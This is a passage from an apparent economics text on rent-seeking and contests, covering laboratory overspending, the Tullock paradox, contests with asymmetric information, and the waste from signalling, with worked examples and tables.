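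Nelson and Ryvkin (2024), in *Contests with sequential moves*, tested Hinnosaar's prediction on 333 students in Florida. Groups of three competed for a prize of 240 points over 25 rounds, with new opponents drawn each round, and each person could spend up to 240 points a round. Some groups chose all at once, and others moved in two or three stages and saw what earlier movers had spent. As a share of the prize, average total spending was:

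| Order of moves | Predicted | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| All three at once | 67% | 106% |
| One, then the other two | 75% | 96% |
| Two, then the third | 75% | 92% |
| One at a time | 79% | 86% |

Spending was predicted to rise from the top of the table to the bottom, but it fell. The differences between neighbouring rows are too small to be conclusive, but the overall decline is clear in the later rounds. When people moved one at a time, the first spent 64 points instead of the predicted 86, and the last spent 80 instead of the predicted 40. Last movers also spent a lot when someone before them had, instead of backing down, and first movers seem to have learned not to provoke them.

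The other surprise in the table, spending of 106 per cent when all three move at once, is an ordinary result in this field. In 1989 Edward Millner and Michael Pratt ran the first laboratory test of Tullock's lottery. They paired people, changed the pairs each round, and offered a prize of $8, for which each person's equilibrium spending is $2. On average, people spent significantly more than that, and the amounts varied widely from person to person although everyone faced the same problem.

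Sheremeta (2013), in *Overbidding and Heterogeneous Behavior in Contest Experiments*, reviewed 30 contest experiments with identical contestants. People spent significantly more than the equilibrium amount in 28 of them. The median excess was 72 per cent, and in those 28 it ranged from 10 to 256 per cent.

How much of the prize this uses up depends on the number of contestants. Two people who each exceed the equilibrium by 72 per cent spend a total of 86 for a prize of 100, so they still come out ahead on average, but four people who do the same spend 129. In an experiment that Sheremeta describes, the excess grew with group size, from 30 per cent with two contestants to 61 per cent with four and 230 per cent with nine, so the groups of nine spent nearly three times what the prize was worth.

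One explanation is that people make mistakes, and that the rules of most experiments push the mistakes upwards. Participants usually receive an endowment that they may keep or spend. Someone who picks an amount at random will spend half of it on average, which is often more than the equilibrium. Sheremeta tested this with groups of four competing for a prize of 120, where the equilibrium is 22.5 each. People with an endowment of 60 spent 29.3 on average and people with 40 spent 21.0, close to the 30 and 20 that random choice would produce. The two studies in the review without significant overspending both set low limits on what people could spend. Sheremeta cautions that a bigger endowment also makes people richer, which might lead them to spend more even without mistakes.

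People may also like winning for its own sake. In another of Sheremeta's experiments, participants who had just played 30 rounds for a prize of 120 were invited to compete once more for a prize of zero. More than 40 per cent of them spent something, and those who spent more in this round had tended to spend more in the earlier ones. Nelson and Ryvkin calculate that in their simultaneous contest, winning would have to be worth about 120 points on top of the 240-point prize to account for what people spent in the last five rounds. If winning were worth that much on top of the prize, people who moved one at a time should have spent 284 points in total, but they spent 182. A taste for winning therefore can't fully explain the spending unless it depends on when people move.

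A third possibility is that people want to do better than their rivals. Spending then helps them both by raising their own chances and by lowering everyone else's. If all n contestants care only about their lead over the average rival, each spends V/n, so together they use up the whole prize. Duffy, Holdahl and colleagues (2026), in *Selection Pressure in Repeated Contests*, gave people a practical reason to care about outperforming their rivals. Groups of four repeatedly divided a prize of 100 in proportion to their spending. After each round, a newcomer replaced one of the four with a probability of one in ten. In some groups the person replaced was chosen at random, and in others it was whoever had earned least in that round.

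Tullock's equilibrium, for people who want to earn as much as they can, is 18.75. For people who want to outdo the others, the equilibrium is 25. When the lowest earner had to leave, average spending was close to 25, which used up about the whole prize. When departure was random, spending was higher and more erratic. Theory predicts the opposite, since people whose survival doesn't depend on relative earnings have less reason to spend. Perhaps the threat of removal made people think harder, or removal eliminated those who didn't.

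Experience probably reduces overspending as well. Chowdhury and Marini (2023), in *Overbidding and heterogeneous behavior in contest experiments*, re-analysed the data from Sheremeta's 30 studies. They estimate that overspending is about 45 percentage points higher when people play only once than when they play repeatedly against changing opponents. They also confirm that larger groups overspend more, and that overspending first rises and then falls as the endowment grows, which suggests that people with a very large endowment care less about the prize. They acknowledge that their analysis falls short of best practice for a meta-analysis, because they lacked the information to give more precise studies more weight.

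Overspending is common but not universal. According to a survey by Chowdhury, Kovenock and Mukherjee (2024), *Experimental Research on Contests*, people also overspend in all-pay auctions with more than two contestants, but not necessarily in those with two, or in tournaments where the best performance wins and performance depends partly on luck.

### National losses and the Tullock paradox

If real contests resembled these experiments, the waste from rent-seeking would be at least as large as the rents. Krueger made the best-known national estimates of these rents. She found that government controls in India created rents worth 7.3 per cent of national income in 1964, mostly from import licences. In Turkey in 1968, she estimated that rents from import licences alone were about 15 per cent of national product. These figures measure only the rents, although they are often quoted as losses.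 At the 50 per cent rate of a two-firm lottery, India would have lost about 3.7 per cent of its national income.

Posner used other economists' estimates of how far regulation had raised prices in American industries such as airlines and road haulage to calculate the extra profit that the higher prices should have brought. He counted all of this profit as a cost, along with the lost trade, and concluded that regulation probably cost the country more than private monopoly did. His totals depend heavily on assuming full dissipation. For the licence with a triangle of 50 and a rectangle of 100, a dissipation rate of 50 per cent would cut the total cost from 150 to 100.

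In a 1992 study, David Laband and John Sophocleus avoided the assumption by adding up what Americans spent in 1985 on transferring wealth or preventing its transfer, including locks, policing, lawsuits and lobbying. Deciding what to count is difficult. A lawyer who contests a will is fighting over existing wealth, while one who drafts a contract may be making a productive deal possible, yet both charge similar fees. The total also covers much more than competing for government favours, so it can't be compared directly with Krueger's or Posner's estimates.

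Visible spending on influence, by contrast, looks small. Companies and interest groups report spending a few billion dollars a year on lobbying the American federal government, which spends several trillion. Most of that budget is not a rent that anyone could win, but even a small part of it would far exceed the spending on lobbying. Tullock pointed out this gap in the 1980s, and economists now call it the Tullock paradox.

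Some of the gap surely comes from spending that goes unmeasured. Lobbying registers would not include the surplus factories that Indian firms built to qualify for import licences, or the years people spent waiting for government jobs. But hidden spending would have to be very large to close the gap, so economists have also looked for reasons contestants might spend less. Dickson and colleagues list several that others have proposed, including dislike of risk, differences in how much contestants value the prize, and uncertainty about how many rivals there are.

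Another explanation on their list, that groups do much of the competing, seems especially promising. Suppose two associations of ten firms each compete for a subsidy of 100, which the winner will share equally among its members. Each firm pays for its own lobbying but would gain only 10, so it leaves most of the lobbying to the others. In equilibrium each association spends 2.5 in total, so the dissipation rate is 5 per cent. Two single firms competing for the same subsidy would spend 25 each. An association that could make its members contribute would spend more, so the explanation works best for loosely organised groups.

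Dickson and colleagues offer an explanation that is meant to cover both the small sums in politics and the large ones in the laboratory. They study contests in which everyone gets a share of the prize, and assume that each further unit of the prize is worth less to a contestant than the one before. Let v(z) be the value of receiving a share z, and let effort cost 1 per unit. The dissipation rate for a prize of size Z is then

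(n − 1)/n · v′(Z/n)

where v′ is the value of one more unit. If a unit of prize is always worth exactly one unit of money, v′ is 1 and this is Tullock's result. If v′ starts high and falls as the share grows, contestants fight hard over small prizes and less hard, relative to what is at stake, over large ones.

For example, suppose that two contestants value a share by its square root, with all amounts in millions:

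| Prize | Total spending | Dissipation rate |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 50,000 | 250% |
| 2 million | 500,000 | 25% |
| 200 million | 5 million | 2.5% |

The same contestants, with the same tastes, together spend more than a small prize is worth but only a small fraction of the value of a large one. Dickson and colleagues doubt that the ratio of money spent to prize money is the right measure in such cases. They propose comparing what contestants lose with what they would have enjoyed if nobody had made any effort. By that measure, the loss is 25 per cent in all three contests in the table.

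The weak point is the assumption that a contestant values the prize and its own spending differently. This is plausible when the prize is a change in policy or a budget for roads, where the first part of what a group wants may matter far more than the last. It is harder to accept for a company that spends money to win money, since a dollar of subsidy buys the same things as a dollar saved on lobbyists. The same problem arises in laboratory experiments with shared prizes, which find overspending (about 30 per cent in one cited experiment) even though participants win and spend the same currency. If this explanation is right, participants would use up more than the whole prize only if the first dollar they won were worth more to them than a dollar they already had. That seems better explained by the pleasure of winning than by diminishing returns to money.

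## When contestants know different things about the prize or each other

Contestants may lack information about the prize or about each other. A mining licence may be worth the same to whichever firm gets it, but only one firm may have surveyed the land. Or each firm may know its own lobbying costs, or its own profit from the licence, but have to guess its rival's. Below, the ministry still uses Tullock's lottery unless stated otherwise.

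In a Bayesian equilibrium, each firm has a plan that sets its spending for everything it might learn, such as "spend 20 if the survey is bad and 90 if it is good", and no firm could raise its expected gain by changing its plan while the others kept theirs. All the firms start from the same odds, and each revises them based on what it learns. If a firm learns nothing, its plan is a single amount.

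### One firm knows what the prize is worth

Suppose two firms compete for a mining licence that is equally likely to be worth 100 or 400. One firm knows the value, and the other knows only the odds. *Information in conflicts* (Wärneryd, 2003) studied contests of this kind, and *Tullock Contests with Asymmetric Information* (Einy, Haimanko and colleagues, 2013) solved them for any finite list of possible values.

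Let x be the uninformed firm's effort and y the informed firm's. If the licence is worth V, the informed firm adds effort until Vx/(x + y)² = 1, which gives

x + y = √(xV), so y = √(xV) − x

The uninformed firm has to choose x without knowing V, so its own condition holds only on average. Writing E for the average over the possible values, the condition is

E[Vy/(x + y)²] = 1

Since (x + y)² equals xV, the expression in brackets is just y/x, and the condition becomes E(y) = x. On average, then, the two firms spend the same. Putting in the formula for y gives √x · E(√V) − x = x, and therefore

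x = (E√V)²/4, with a total of (E√V)²/2

If both firms knew the value, each would spend V/4. If neither did, each would spend E(V)/4. Either way they would spend E(V)/2 between them on average. For the mining licence, √V is 10 or 20, so its average is 15 and the uninformed firm spends 56.25:

| Value of the licence | Uninformed firm spends | Informed firm spends | Informed firm's chance of winning |
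|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 56.25 | 18.75 | 25% |
| 400 | 56.25 | 93.75 | 62.5% |
| Average | 56.25 | 56.25 | 43.75% |

The two firms together spend 112.5 on average, compared with 125 if they had the same information, because unequal knowledge makes their chances of winning unequal. Aiche, Einy and colleagues (2017), in *Information Advantage in Tullock Contests*, show that in a lottery between two contestants who value the prize equally, each contestant's expected effort is the average of V · p₁ · p₂, where V is the prize's value and p₁ and p₂ are their chances of winning. This holds whatever either contestant knows. The product p₁p₂ is highest, at a quarter, when both have an even chance. Here the informed firm is the underdog for a poor licence and the favourite for a good one, so the chances are never even.

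The informed firm wins less often but has a higher expected gain, 81.25 compared with 56.25 for the uninformed firm. The uninformed firm spends too much on poor licences and too little on good ones, so it wins mostly poor ones. The licences it wins are worth 200 on average, compared with 314 for those the informed firm wins.

The value of a survey can be worked out from the same figures. If neither firm had one, each would expect to gain 62.5. If one firm commissioned a survey and its rival knew, the survey would raise that firm's expected gain by 18.75 and lower the rival's by 6.25. The rival could recover the 6.25 with its own survey, but the two firms would then spend a total of 125 on lobbying again. If a survey costs 10, only one firm will buy one, and the 12.5 saved on lobbying will barely cover its cost.

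The solution above assumes that the informed firm competes even for the least valuable licence. Einy and colleagues show that it does so if √v₁ > E(√V)/2, where v₁ is the lowest possible value. This condition always holds if the highest value is less than four times the lowest. With two equally likely values, it holds if the higher is less than nine times the lower. If the mining licence were equally likely to be worth 100 or 1,600, the informed firm would spend nothing when it was worth 100 and 355.6 when it was worth 1,600. Its rival would spend 177.8 without knowing the licence's value, and would win two times in three.

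Total spending then averages 355.6, again less than the 425 that equally informed firms would spend. Einy and colleagues left open whether the total is always lower when the informed firm sometimes stays out. It can't be higher, because the formula V · p₁ · p₂ applies in that case too, and p₁p₂ is at most a quarter.

With three contestants, the rule that everyone spends the same on average no longer holds. In an example from Einy and colleagues, the prize is equally likely to be worth 100 or 200, and two contestants know its value while the third does not. The uninformed contestant spends 30.9, and the informed ones average 33.6 each. In another of their examples, one informed contestant faces seven uninformed ones. The informed contestant stays out whenever the prize is worth 100, yet wins 13.1 per cent of the time overall, compared with 12.4 per cent for each of the others. However many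 contestants there are, though, one who knows everything a rival knows, and perhaps more, never expects to earn less than that rival.

Unequal knowledge reduces spending more in an all-pay auction, where the highest effort always wins. With a licence worth 100 or 400, average total spending is 175 under a formula that Einy and colleagues report, compared with 250 if both firms had the same information. On average, the uninformed firm breaks even and the informed firm gains the remaining 75. Wärneryd (2013), in *Common-value contests with asymmetric information*, finds that the two firms win equally often under this rule, so the informed firm's lower chance of winning is specific to contests where luck plays a part.

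### Each firm knows only its own cost

Now suppose the licence is worth 100 to both firms, but each firm's cost per unit of effort is either 1 or 2, with equal chance and independently of the other's. Under complete information, both firms know both costs. Under private information, each knows only its own. In a third case, neither firm knows even its own cost, perhaps because neither has lobbied this ministry before.

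Under complete information, two firms with a unit cost of 1 each exert 25 units of effort, as before, and two firms with a unit cost of 2 each exert 12.5. When their costs differ, the lower-cost firm exerts 22.2 and the higher-cost firm 11.1. Averaged over the four equally likely cost combinations, total effort is 35.4 and uses 47.2 units of resources.

Under private information, let a be the effort of a firm with a unit cost of 1 and b that of a firm with a unit cost of 2. Each has an even chance of meeting a rival like itself. Multiplying each firm's condition for the best effort by the effort itself gives

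a = 12.5 + 50ab/(a + b)² and 2b = 12.5 + 50ab/(a + b)²

The right-hand sides are the same, so a = 2b, which makes a 23.6 and b 11.8. Firms that know neither cost act as if both costs were 1.5, the average, and make 16.7 units each. The totals are:

| What the firms know | Expected effort | Expected resource cost |
|---|---|---|
| Both costs | 35.4 | 47.2 |
| Only their own cost | 35.4 | 47.2 |
| Neither cost | 33.3 | 50 |

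Firms that know neither their own cost nor their rival's make the least effort but use the most resources. Their efforts are always equal, so on average half of their effort comes from firms with a unit cost of 2, and the average cost of a unit is 1.5. A firm that knows its own cost makes twice as much effort when its unit cost is 1 as when it is 2, which lowers the average to 1.33.

Wasser (2010), in *Rent-seeking Contests under Symmetric and Asymmetric Information*, proves that two or more contestants with the same average cost make the least effort when nobody knows any cost, but they still use at least as many resources as they would under private information. In Wasser's calculations for ten contestants with costs spread evenly between 0.5 and 1.5, the dissipation rate is 71 per cent under complete information, 78 per cent under private information and 90 per cent when nobody knows any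 cost.

### Why private information has no consistent effect

Complete and private information give the same totals in the table because of the even odds. A firm with a unit cost of 1 that knows its rival's cost spends 25 or 22.2 with equal chance, and one that doesn't know spends 23.6, the average of the two. David Malueg and Andrew Yates found this match in 2004 for two equally likely types of contestant. Wasser shows that it disappears when the odds change. With the same two costs, expected effort is:

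| Chance that a firm's unit cost is 1 | Both costs known | Only own cost known | Neither cost known |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 29.7 | 29.9 | 28.6 |
| 50% | 35.4 | 35.4 | 33.3 |
| 75% | 42.2 | 41.9 | 40.0 |

Firms compete hardest when they expect an even match. If most firms have low costs, a low-cost firm expects an even match and spends heavily, while a high-cost firm expects to be outmatched and holds back. This widens the gap between their efforts, so a contest between them is more lopsided than it would be if they knew each other's costs. If most firms have high costs, the gap narrows and the contest is less lopsided. Wasser finds a similar pattern when costs can take any value in a range, and concludes that there is no general ranking. In these examples the difference is less than 1 per cent, so for two firms, knowing their own costs seems to matter much more than knowing each other's.

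General results are scarce because the equations rarely have an exact solution. Terrance Hurley and Jason Shogren relied on numerical examples in 1998, and Mark Fey proved in 2008 that an equilibrium exists for two contestants whose costs are spread evenly over a range. Fey's calculations suggested that a contestant who doesn't know its rival's cost spends less than it would against a rival it knows has the same cost. Wasser proves this for any two-player lottery. Here, a low-cost firm spends 23.6 instead of 25. Wasser's calculations suggest that the result can fail with more than two contestants.

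Some of these results change if the firms are unsure about valuations instead of costs. Suppose effort costs 1 a unit and the licence is worth either 100 or 50 to each firm, with equal probability. A firm that values it at 50 behaves like the earlier firm with a unit cost of 2, so expected total effort is again 35.4 under complete or private information. But firms that know only the average valuation of 75 spend 18.75 each, or 37.5 in total, so ignorance now raises effort. Hurley and Shogren found an example of this, and Wasser later proved it for two-player lotteries in which both contestants have the same average valuation.

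In this example, each unit of effort costs 1, so ignorance also raises the resource cost. The average loss from giving the licence to the wrong firm rises too, from 8.3 when firms know their own valuations to 12.5 when neither does, because informed firms compete harder when the licence is worth more to them.

Even the ranking by resources used depends on the contest success function. Wasser also considers a rule that gives each contestant some free credit towards winning. Suppose two firms compete for a prize of 100, each with a credit of 25 units of effort, and their costs per unit of effort are spread evenly between 0.5 and 1.5. If the firms don't know their costs, they spend nothing, because effort isn't worth making at the average cost of 1. If they do know, they use up about 6 per cent of the prize, because firms with low costs still compete.

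All of this assumes that firms know the odds of each possible type of rival, which is a lot to expect. Gallice (2014), in *Rent-seeking contests with private valuations*, supposes that contestants know only their own valuation and the average one, v̄. Each expects its rivals to behave as they would if everyone valued the prize at v̄. With two contestants, one that values the prize at v then spends

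½√(v̄v) − v̄/4

or nothing if this is negative. In one of Gallice's examples, four contestants value the prize at 36, 25, 16 and 9, and all know that the average for such contestants is 16. They spend 9, 6, 3 and 0. The second expects to win 40 per cent of the time but actually wins 33 per cent, because it has underestimated its rivals.

This is not a Bayesian equilibrium, since contestants expect their rivals to ignore differences in valuation that they themselves take into account. But the efforts can be very similar to those in equilibrium. For the firms that value the licence at 100 or 50, Gallice's formula gives 24.6 and 11.9, compared with 23.6 and 11.8 in equilibrium. The earlier predictions may therefore be roughly right even for firms that know much less about their rivals than the theory requires.

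### When a firm wants its rival to know its strength

A firm with a secret may not benefit from keeping it. Epstein and Mealem, in *Who Gains from Information Asymmetry?*, study a contest in which everyone knows how effective one contestant is, while only the other contestant knows its own effectiveness. Suppose both firms value the licence at 100 and the rival's unit cost is 1. The examples below, worked here from their model, give the informed firm one of two equally likely unit costs:

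| Possible costs | Actual cost | Expected gain if the rival knows it | Expected gain if the rival doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | 1 | 25 | 26.7 |
| 1 or 2 | 2 | 11.1 | 10.1 |
| 0.25 or 1 | 0.25 | 64 | 59.2 |
| 0.25 or 1 | 1 | 25 | 29.0 |

A firm with a cost of 0.25 wants its rival to know its cost because the rival will then largely give up, and a firm with a cost of 2 wants the same because the rival will then not compete hard. Only a firm with the same cost as its rival gains from secrecy, since the rival would spend more if it knew they were equal.

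This makes costs hard to keep secret if firms can prove them. In the last example, a firm with a cost of 0.25 would publish proof, so a rival would conclude that a firm that published nothing had a cost of 1. Epstein and Mealem find that the contest then becomes one of complete information. If firms can lie, however, their announcements don't reveal their costs, because a firm with a cost of 1 would also claim to have a cost of 0.25.

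Secrecy can raise or lower the waste. If the informed firm's cost is 1 or 2, the two firms use 46.6 of resources on average when the rival doesn't know the cost and 47.2 when it does. If the cost is 0.25 or 1, they use 42.6 when the rival doesn't know and 41.0 when it does. Before trying to reduce waste by publishing what it knows about lobbyists, a government would need to know whether the firm with the secret is likely to be stronger or weaker than its rival.

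### What happens when the organiser reveals the contestants' strengths

An organiser may be able to decide what contestants learn about each other. Suppose two firms compete in an all-pay auction, and each firm's valuation of the prize is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. If each firm knows only its own valuation, they spend 33.3 in total on average. If the organiser reveals both valuations, they spend 27.8 on average, because the weaker firm sometimes stays out and the stronger one can then win with a low bid.

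Boosey, Brookins and Ryvkin (2025), in *Entry and disclosure in group contests*, show that this holds generally for individuals in such auctions, even when they first decide whether to enter. Earlier studies that they review find that revealing only the number of entrants in Tullock's lottery does not change expected total effort. A register of competitors may therefore do less harm than the register of spending in Hinnosaar's model, where seeing what rivals had spent increased the waste.

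Boosey and colleagues find a different response in groups where only the best effort counts, as when an official listens only to the most persuasive lobbyist on each side. Members who don't know who else has joined, or how much the others value winning, hold back in the hope that someone else will do the work. If members learn about their own group but not the others, the one who values winning most knows that nobody else will step in, and total spending rises. If everyone learns about every group, total spending may rise or fall. More people enter, but the leading members of at most two groups then spend anything, and the weaker of the two may give up.

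Whether information encourages effort may also depend on how the leader's effort changes the return on the trailing contestant's effort. Under Tullock's rule, if a firm spends 20 against a rival's 30, one more unit raises its chance of winning by about 1.2 percentage points. If the rival spends 40, the gain is only about 1.1 points. Sorokin and Matros (2026), in *Suppression and Empowerment in Contests*, call this suppression. They use "empowerment" for the opposite case, in which the leader's effort makes the trailing contestant's effort more productive. This might happen in a patent race if the leader's discoveries leak out and help its rival's research.

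Sorokin and Matros study both cases with a simpler, non-Tullock contest success function. They find that when contestants' private costs vary more, effort falls under suppression and rises under empowerment. An organiser who wants to maximise effort should therefore tell contestants nothing about their own costs under suppression and everything under empowerment.

This advice doesn't apply to every suppressive contest. Tullock's rule is always suppressive, yet the firms with unit costs of 1 or 2 made more effort when they knew their own costs (35.4) than when they didn't (33.3). The effect of information also depends on how effort responds to cost. Under Tullock's rule, halving both firms' costs doubles their effort, so the extra effort when costs are low outweighs the reduction when they are high. In Sorokin and Matros's model, when a lead neither suppresses nor empowers, effort falls in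 a straight line as cost rises, so the two changes cancel out.

### Firms that don't know whom to lobby

Firms may know all about each other and the prize but not know who in the ministry decides. In *Ambiguous Political Power and Contest Efforts*, Epstein, Milchtaich and colleagues consider two officials, only one of whom has power. Two identical firms each receive a tip about which official that is, and both tips have the same probability of being correct. Anything a firm spends on the powerless official is wasted even from the firm's own point of view.

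Two firms compete for a prize of 100, and each gets a tip about which of two officials matters. If the tips are worthless, each firm splits its spending equally between the officials, and the firms spend 50 in total. They also spend 50 if the tips are always right, but all of it goes to the official who matters. They spend less when the tips are informative but imperfect. If the tips are independent, total spending is lowest, at just over 40, when each tip is right about 85 per cent of the time. Each firm then spends 18.9 on the official its tip names and 1.3 on the other.

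Spending falls because the firms' tips sometimes differ. At 85 per cent accuracy this happens a quarter of the time, and the firms then spend most of their money on different officials. The firm with the correct tip far outspends the other on the official who matters, so a little more spending by either would hardly change the outcome. If both firms always received the same tip, right or wrong, they would remain evenly matched and spend 50 however accurate the tip was.

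Lobbying could therefore rise or fall if a ministry became slightly more open about who makes its decisions, depending on how much the firms already knew. Epstein and colleagues point out that powerless officials have a reason to keep firms uncertain, since some of the lobbying reaches them only because firms might believe they are important. The model leaves out any spending by those officials to appear important, which would offset part of the saving.

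### Experiments with private information

Laboratory experiments offer only limited support for these predictions. Brookins and Ryvkin (2025), in *An experimental study of bidding in contests of incomplete information*, first published in 2014, ran contests with two or four people. In some, everyone had the same known cost; in others, costs differed and everyone knew them; in the rest, people knew only their own cost. Theory predicts that information affects spending differently in pairs than in larger groups, but the results only partly matched the predictions.

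That is unsurprising, because some of the effects are small. In the two-firm examples with unit costs of 1 and 2, total effort differed by less than 1 per cent between complete and private information. An experiment would need a great many participants to detect such a small effect when people overspend as much as Sheremeta found.

People may also simplify the problem instead of solving it. In *Sequential Contests with Incomplete Information*, Brookins, Matros and Tzachrista had one person move before the other in contests where the two valued the prize equally, valued it differently, or didn't know each other's valuation. Simple mental shortcuts explained people's choices better than the equilibrium did. If lobbyists do the same, a change in what they know will affect their spending only if it changes the shortcut they use.

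The clearest failure concerns prizes of uncertain value. *Valuation Structure in Incomplete Information Contests* reports an experiment with all-pay auctions in which the prize's value was the same for everyone, different for each person, or a mixture of the two. Average spending exceeded the equilibrium in all three cases. When part of the value was common to everyone, people often spent more than the prize was worth on average to someone who won it, so they could expect to lose money. The uninformed firm bidding for the mining licence would make the same mistake if it based its spending on the average value of 250 and forgot that the licences it won would be worth only 200 on average.

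## When effort is meant to show quality

So far effort has won the licence directly, and the ministry has drawn no conclusions from it. Suppose instead that the ministry wants to choose the firm that would run the service best, but only the firms know how good they are. Asking them wouldn't help, because both would claim to be excellent. But the ministry might learn something from a long and detailed submission if a good firm can write one for less money than a bad firm. Economists call this signalling, which means that a contestant spends resources to change what others believe about its quality.

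*Job Market Signaling* (Spence 1973) introduced the idea with an employer who can't tell how productive workers are before hiring them. With Spence's figures multiplied by 100, half the workers produce 100 and the other half 200. Education doesn't make them more productive, but y units of it cost a less productive worker y in money and trouble, and a more productive worker only y/2. Suppose the employer pays 200 to anyone with at least 120 units and 100 to everyone else. A less productive worker would have to spend 120 to earn an extra 100, so gets no education. A more productive worker spends 60 for the same raise, so gets exactly 120 units. The employer's beliefs about education turn out to be correct, so it has no reason to change them.

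This is a separating equilibrium, in which contestants of different quality choose different amounts of effort, so an observer can work out their quality from their effort. This equilibrium depends on education costing productive workers less than it costs others. If it cost everyone the same, everyone would make the same choice and the employer would learn nothing.

Any threshold between 100 and 200 separates the workers equally well, but a higher one uses up more resources. The more productive workers therefore spend between 50 and 100 to earn an extra 100. If nobody could signal, the employer would pay everyone the average, 150. With signalling, the less productive workers get 100 and the more productive keep between 100 and 150 after paying for their education, so everyone is worse off. If only a quarter of workers were highly productive, the average would be 125, and those workers would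 gain from signalling at any threshold below 150. Autor concludes in *Education, Human Capital, and Labor Market Signaling* that a free market can produce too much information, because information may cost more to disclose than it is worth.

Education can also use up resources without revealing anything. Suppose the employer assumes that anyone with fewer than 40 units is unproductive, and draws no conclusion about anyone with 40 or more. Both kinds of worker then get 40 units of education, because their wage would otherwise fall from 150 to 100. Spence points out that such a requirement can persist although it serves no purpose. Everyone meets it, so the employer never finds out whether workers with less education really are unproductive.

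### The waste ratio

In *How Wasteful is Signaling?*, Frankel and Kartik (2026) ask what share of the benefit of being recognised is lost to signalling. Their waste ratio divides the cost of a contestant's signal by what the contestant would gain from proving its quality for free instead of being taken for the lowest-quality type. Unlike the dissipation rate, which adds up everyone's costs, the waste ratio describes one contestant of a given quality.

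Let quality be a number from zero upwards. Being seen as quality z is worth Vzᵇ, and an effort of a costs a contestant of quality q

D(a)/qˢ

where D(a) is the difficulty of the effort, which is the same for everyone. The exponent b measures how steeply rewards rise with perceived quality: if quality looks 1 per cent higher, the reward is about b per cent larger. The exponent s measures how quickly effort gets cheaper for better contestants: if quality is 1 per cent higher, any given effort costs about s per cent less.

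Write K(z) for the difficulty of the effort that contestants of quality z make. A contestant of quality q can pass for quality z by making the same effort, which would leave it with

Vzᵇ − K(z)/qˢ

It does best where a small increase in z adds as much to the reward as to the cost:

bVzᵇ⁻¹ = K′(z)/qˢ

In a separating equilibrium nobody gains by imitating anyone else, so the best z must be the contestant's own q. Putting z = q and multiplying by qˢ gives

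K′(q) = bVqᵇ⁺ˢ⁻¹

A contestant of quality zero makes no effort, since observers will recognise it anyway, so K(0) = 0. Integrating from zero to q gives

K(q) = V · b/(b + s) · qᵇ⁺ˢ

The contestant's actual cost is K(q)/qˢ, or b/(b + s) times Vqᵇ. Since the reward is Vqᵇ, the waste ratio is

b/(b + s)

When b and s are both 1, signalling uses up half the reward. For example, if V is 100, a firm of quality 0.8 would gain 80 from being recognised and spends 40 on its signal. The table shows why it doesn't pretend to be better or worse:

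| Quality it passes for | Reward | Cost of the signal | Left for the firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 60 | 22.5 | 37.5 |
| 0.7 | 70 | 30.6 | 39.4 |
| 0.8 | 80 | 40 | 40 |
| 0.9 | 90 | 50.6 | 39.4 |
| 1.0 | 100 | 62.5 | 37.5 |

Steeper rewards make imitation more tempting, so good firms must spend more to deter it. With b at 2 and s at 1, the waste ratio is two thirds. A larger cost advantage makes imitation harder, and with b at 1 and s at 3, the ratio is a quarter. When s is uncertain, the formula can still give a range. Frankel and Kartik show that if b is 2 and s is between 1 and 3, signalling uses up 40 to 67 per cent of the reward.

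The ratio doesn't depend on how common each quality is. If the ministry knew a firm's quality for certain, the firm would spend nothing, but if the ministry saw even a tiny chance of every quality down to zero, the firm would have to spend the full b/(b + s). A real ministry seems unlikely to demand so much proof from a firm it was almost sure about. Frankel and Kartik study only separating equilibria. They acknowledge that some economists object to this and that waste can be lower when contestants of similar quality make the same effort.

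### Harder tasks and larger stakes

Making the task harder doesn't reduce the waste, because the signal must still cost enough to deter weaker firms. Suppose that effort consists of writing pages, each with a difficulty of 1. The firm of quality 0.8 writes 32 pages at a cost of 1.25 each, or 40 in total. If new rules make every page twice as hard to write, the firm can show the same quality with 16 pages, which still cost 40. If total difficulty instead rises with the square of the number of pages, the firm writes about 5.7 pages, again at a total cost of 40.

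Larger stakes leave the ratio unchanged for a different reason. Doubling V doubles both the reward and the resources used for the signal, so half the reward is still lost. A smaller prize would therefore reduce the resources used in the same proportion.

Both results require multiplicative costs, where the cost of a signal is its difficulty multiplied by a factor that depends only on the contestant's quality. Frankel and Kartik give two examples, both with b = 1, in which costs are not multiplicative. If the cost is a²/(q + a), better contestants have an advantage at low effort, but at very high effort the cost is about the same for everyone. Higher stakes lead contestants to make large efforts, and the waste ratio rises from about 50 per cent towards 100 per cent. If the cost is a²/q + a³/q², the advantage of better contestants grows with effort, and higher stakes lower the ratio from about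 50 per cent towards 33 per cent.

Frankel and Kartik apply the result to college admissions in the United States, where tests have become shorter and simpler to reduce stress, while some critics want harder ones. If their assumptions hold, making tests simpler or harder would not change the share of the benefit that students use up in preparing. A test that gave able students a larger advantage would reduce that share by raising s. Tools that let weak applicants imitate strong ones would lower s and increase the waste. The result could also fail if students differ in test-taking skill as well as ability, because a high score would then no longer identify the most able students.

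### Tournaments for a single prize

The same formula covers a contest for the licence. Suppose each of N firms has a quality between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and knows only its own. The ministry gives the licence to the firm it infers to be the best. A firm that passes for quality z wins if all N − 1 rivals are worse, which has a probability of zᴺ⁻¹. Its expected reward is therefore Vzᴺ⁻¹, so b is N − 1. With s = 1, the waste ratio is

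(N − 1)/N

which is also the dissipation rate in Tullock's lottery. For two firms and a prize of 100, a firm of quality q spends 50q. That averages 25, exactly what each firm spends in the lottery. But the signalling firms spend anything from 0 to 50 depending on their quality, and the better firm always wins.

Frankel and Kartik also interpret the ratio, when s is 1, as the average quality of the best rival, given that the firm wins, divided by the firm's own quality. If a firm of quality 0.8 beats a single rival, the rival's quality averages 0.4, so the ratio is 0.5. If it beats nine rivals, the best of them averages 0.72, so the ratio is 0.9. Waste rises with the number of firms because the best rival's quality gets closer, on average, to the winner's.

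A larger s slows this rise but can't stop it. With s at 3, the ratio is 25 per cent for two firms, 75 per cent for ten and 97 per cent for a hundred. Adding prizes reduces the share of the prize value wasted. If three firms compete for one licence worth 100 and s is 1, they use up 67 per cent of its value on average. With two such licences, they use up 42 per cent of the combined value, because a middling firm now has a good chance of winning without passing for the best.

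The match with Tullock's lottery breaks down when each extra unit of effort costs more than the last. Doubling the cost of every unit makes no difference to the share used up in either model, since firms make half the effort. But if cost rises with the square of effort, the two models give different answers:

| Firms | How cost rises | Tullock's lottery | Signalling tournament |
|---|---|---|---|
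| 2 | In proportion to effort | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | With the square of effort | 25% | 50% |
| 10 | In proportion to effort | 90% | 90% |
| 10 | With the square of effort | 45% | 90% |

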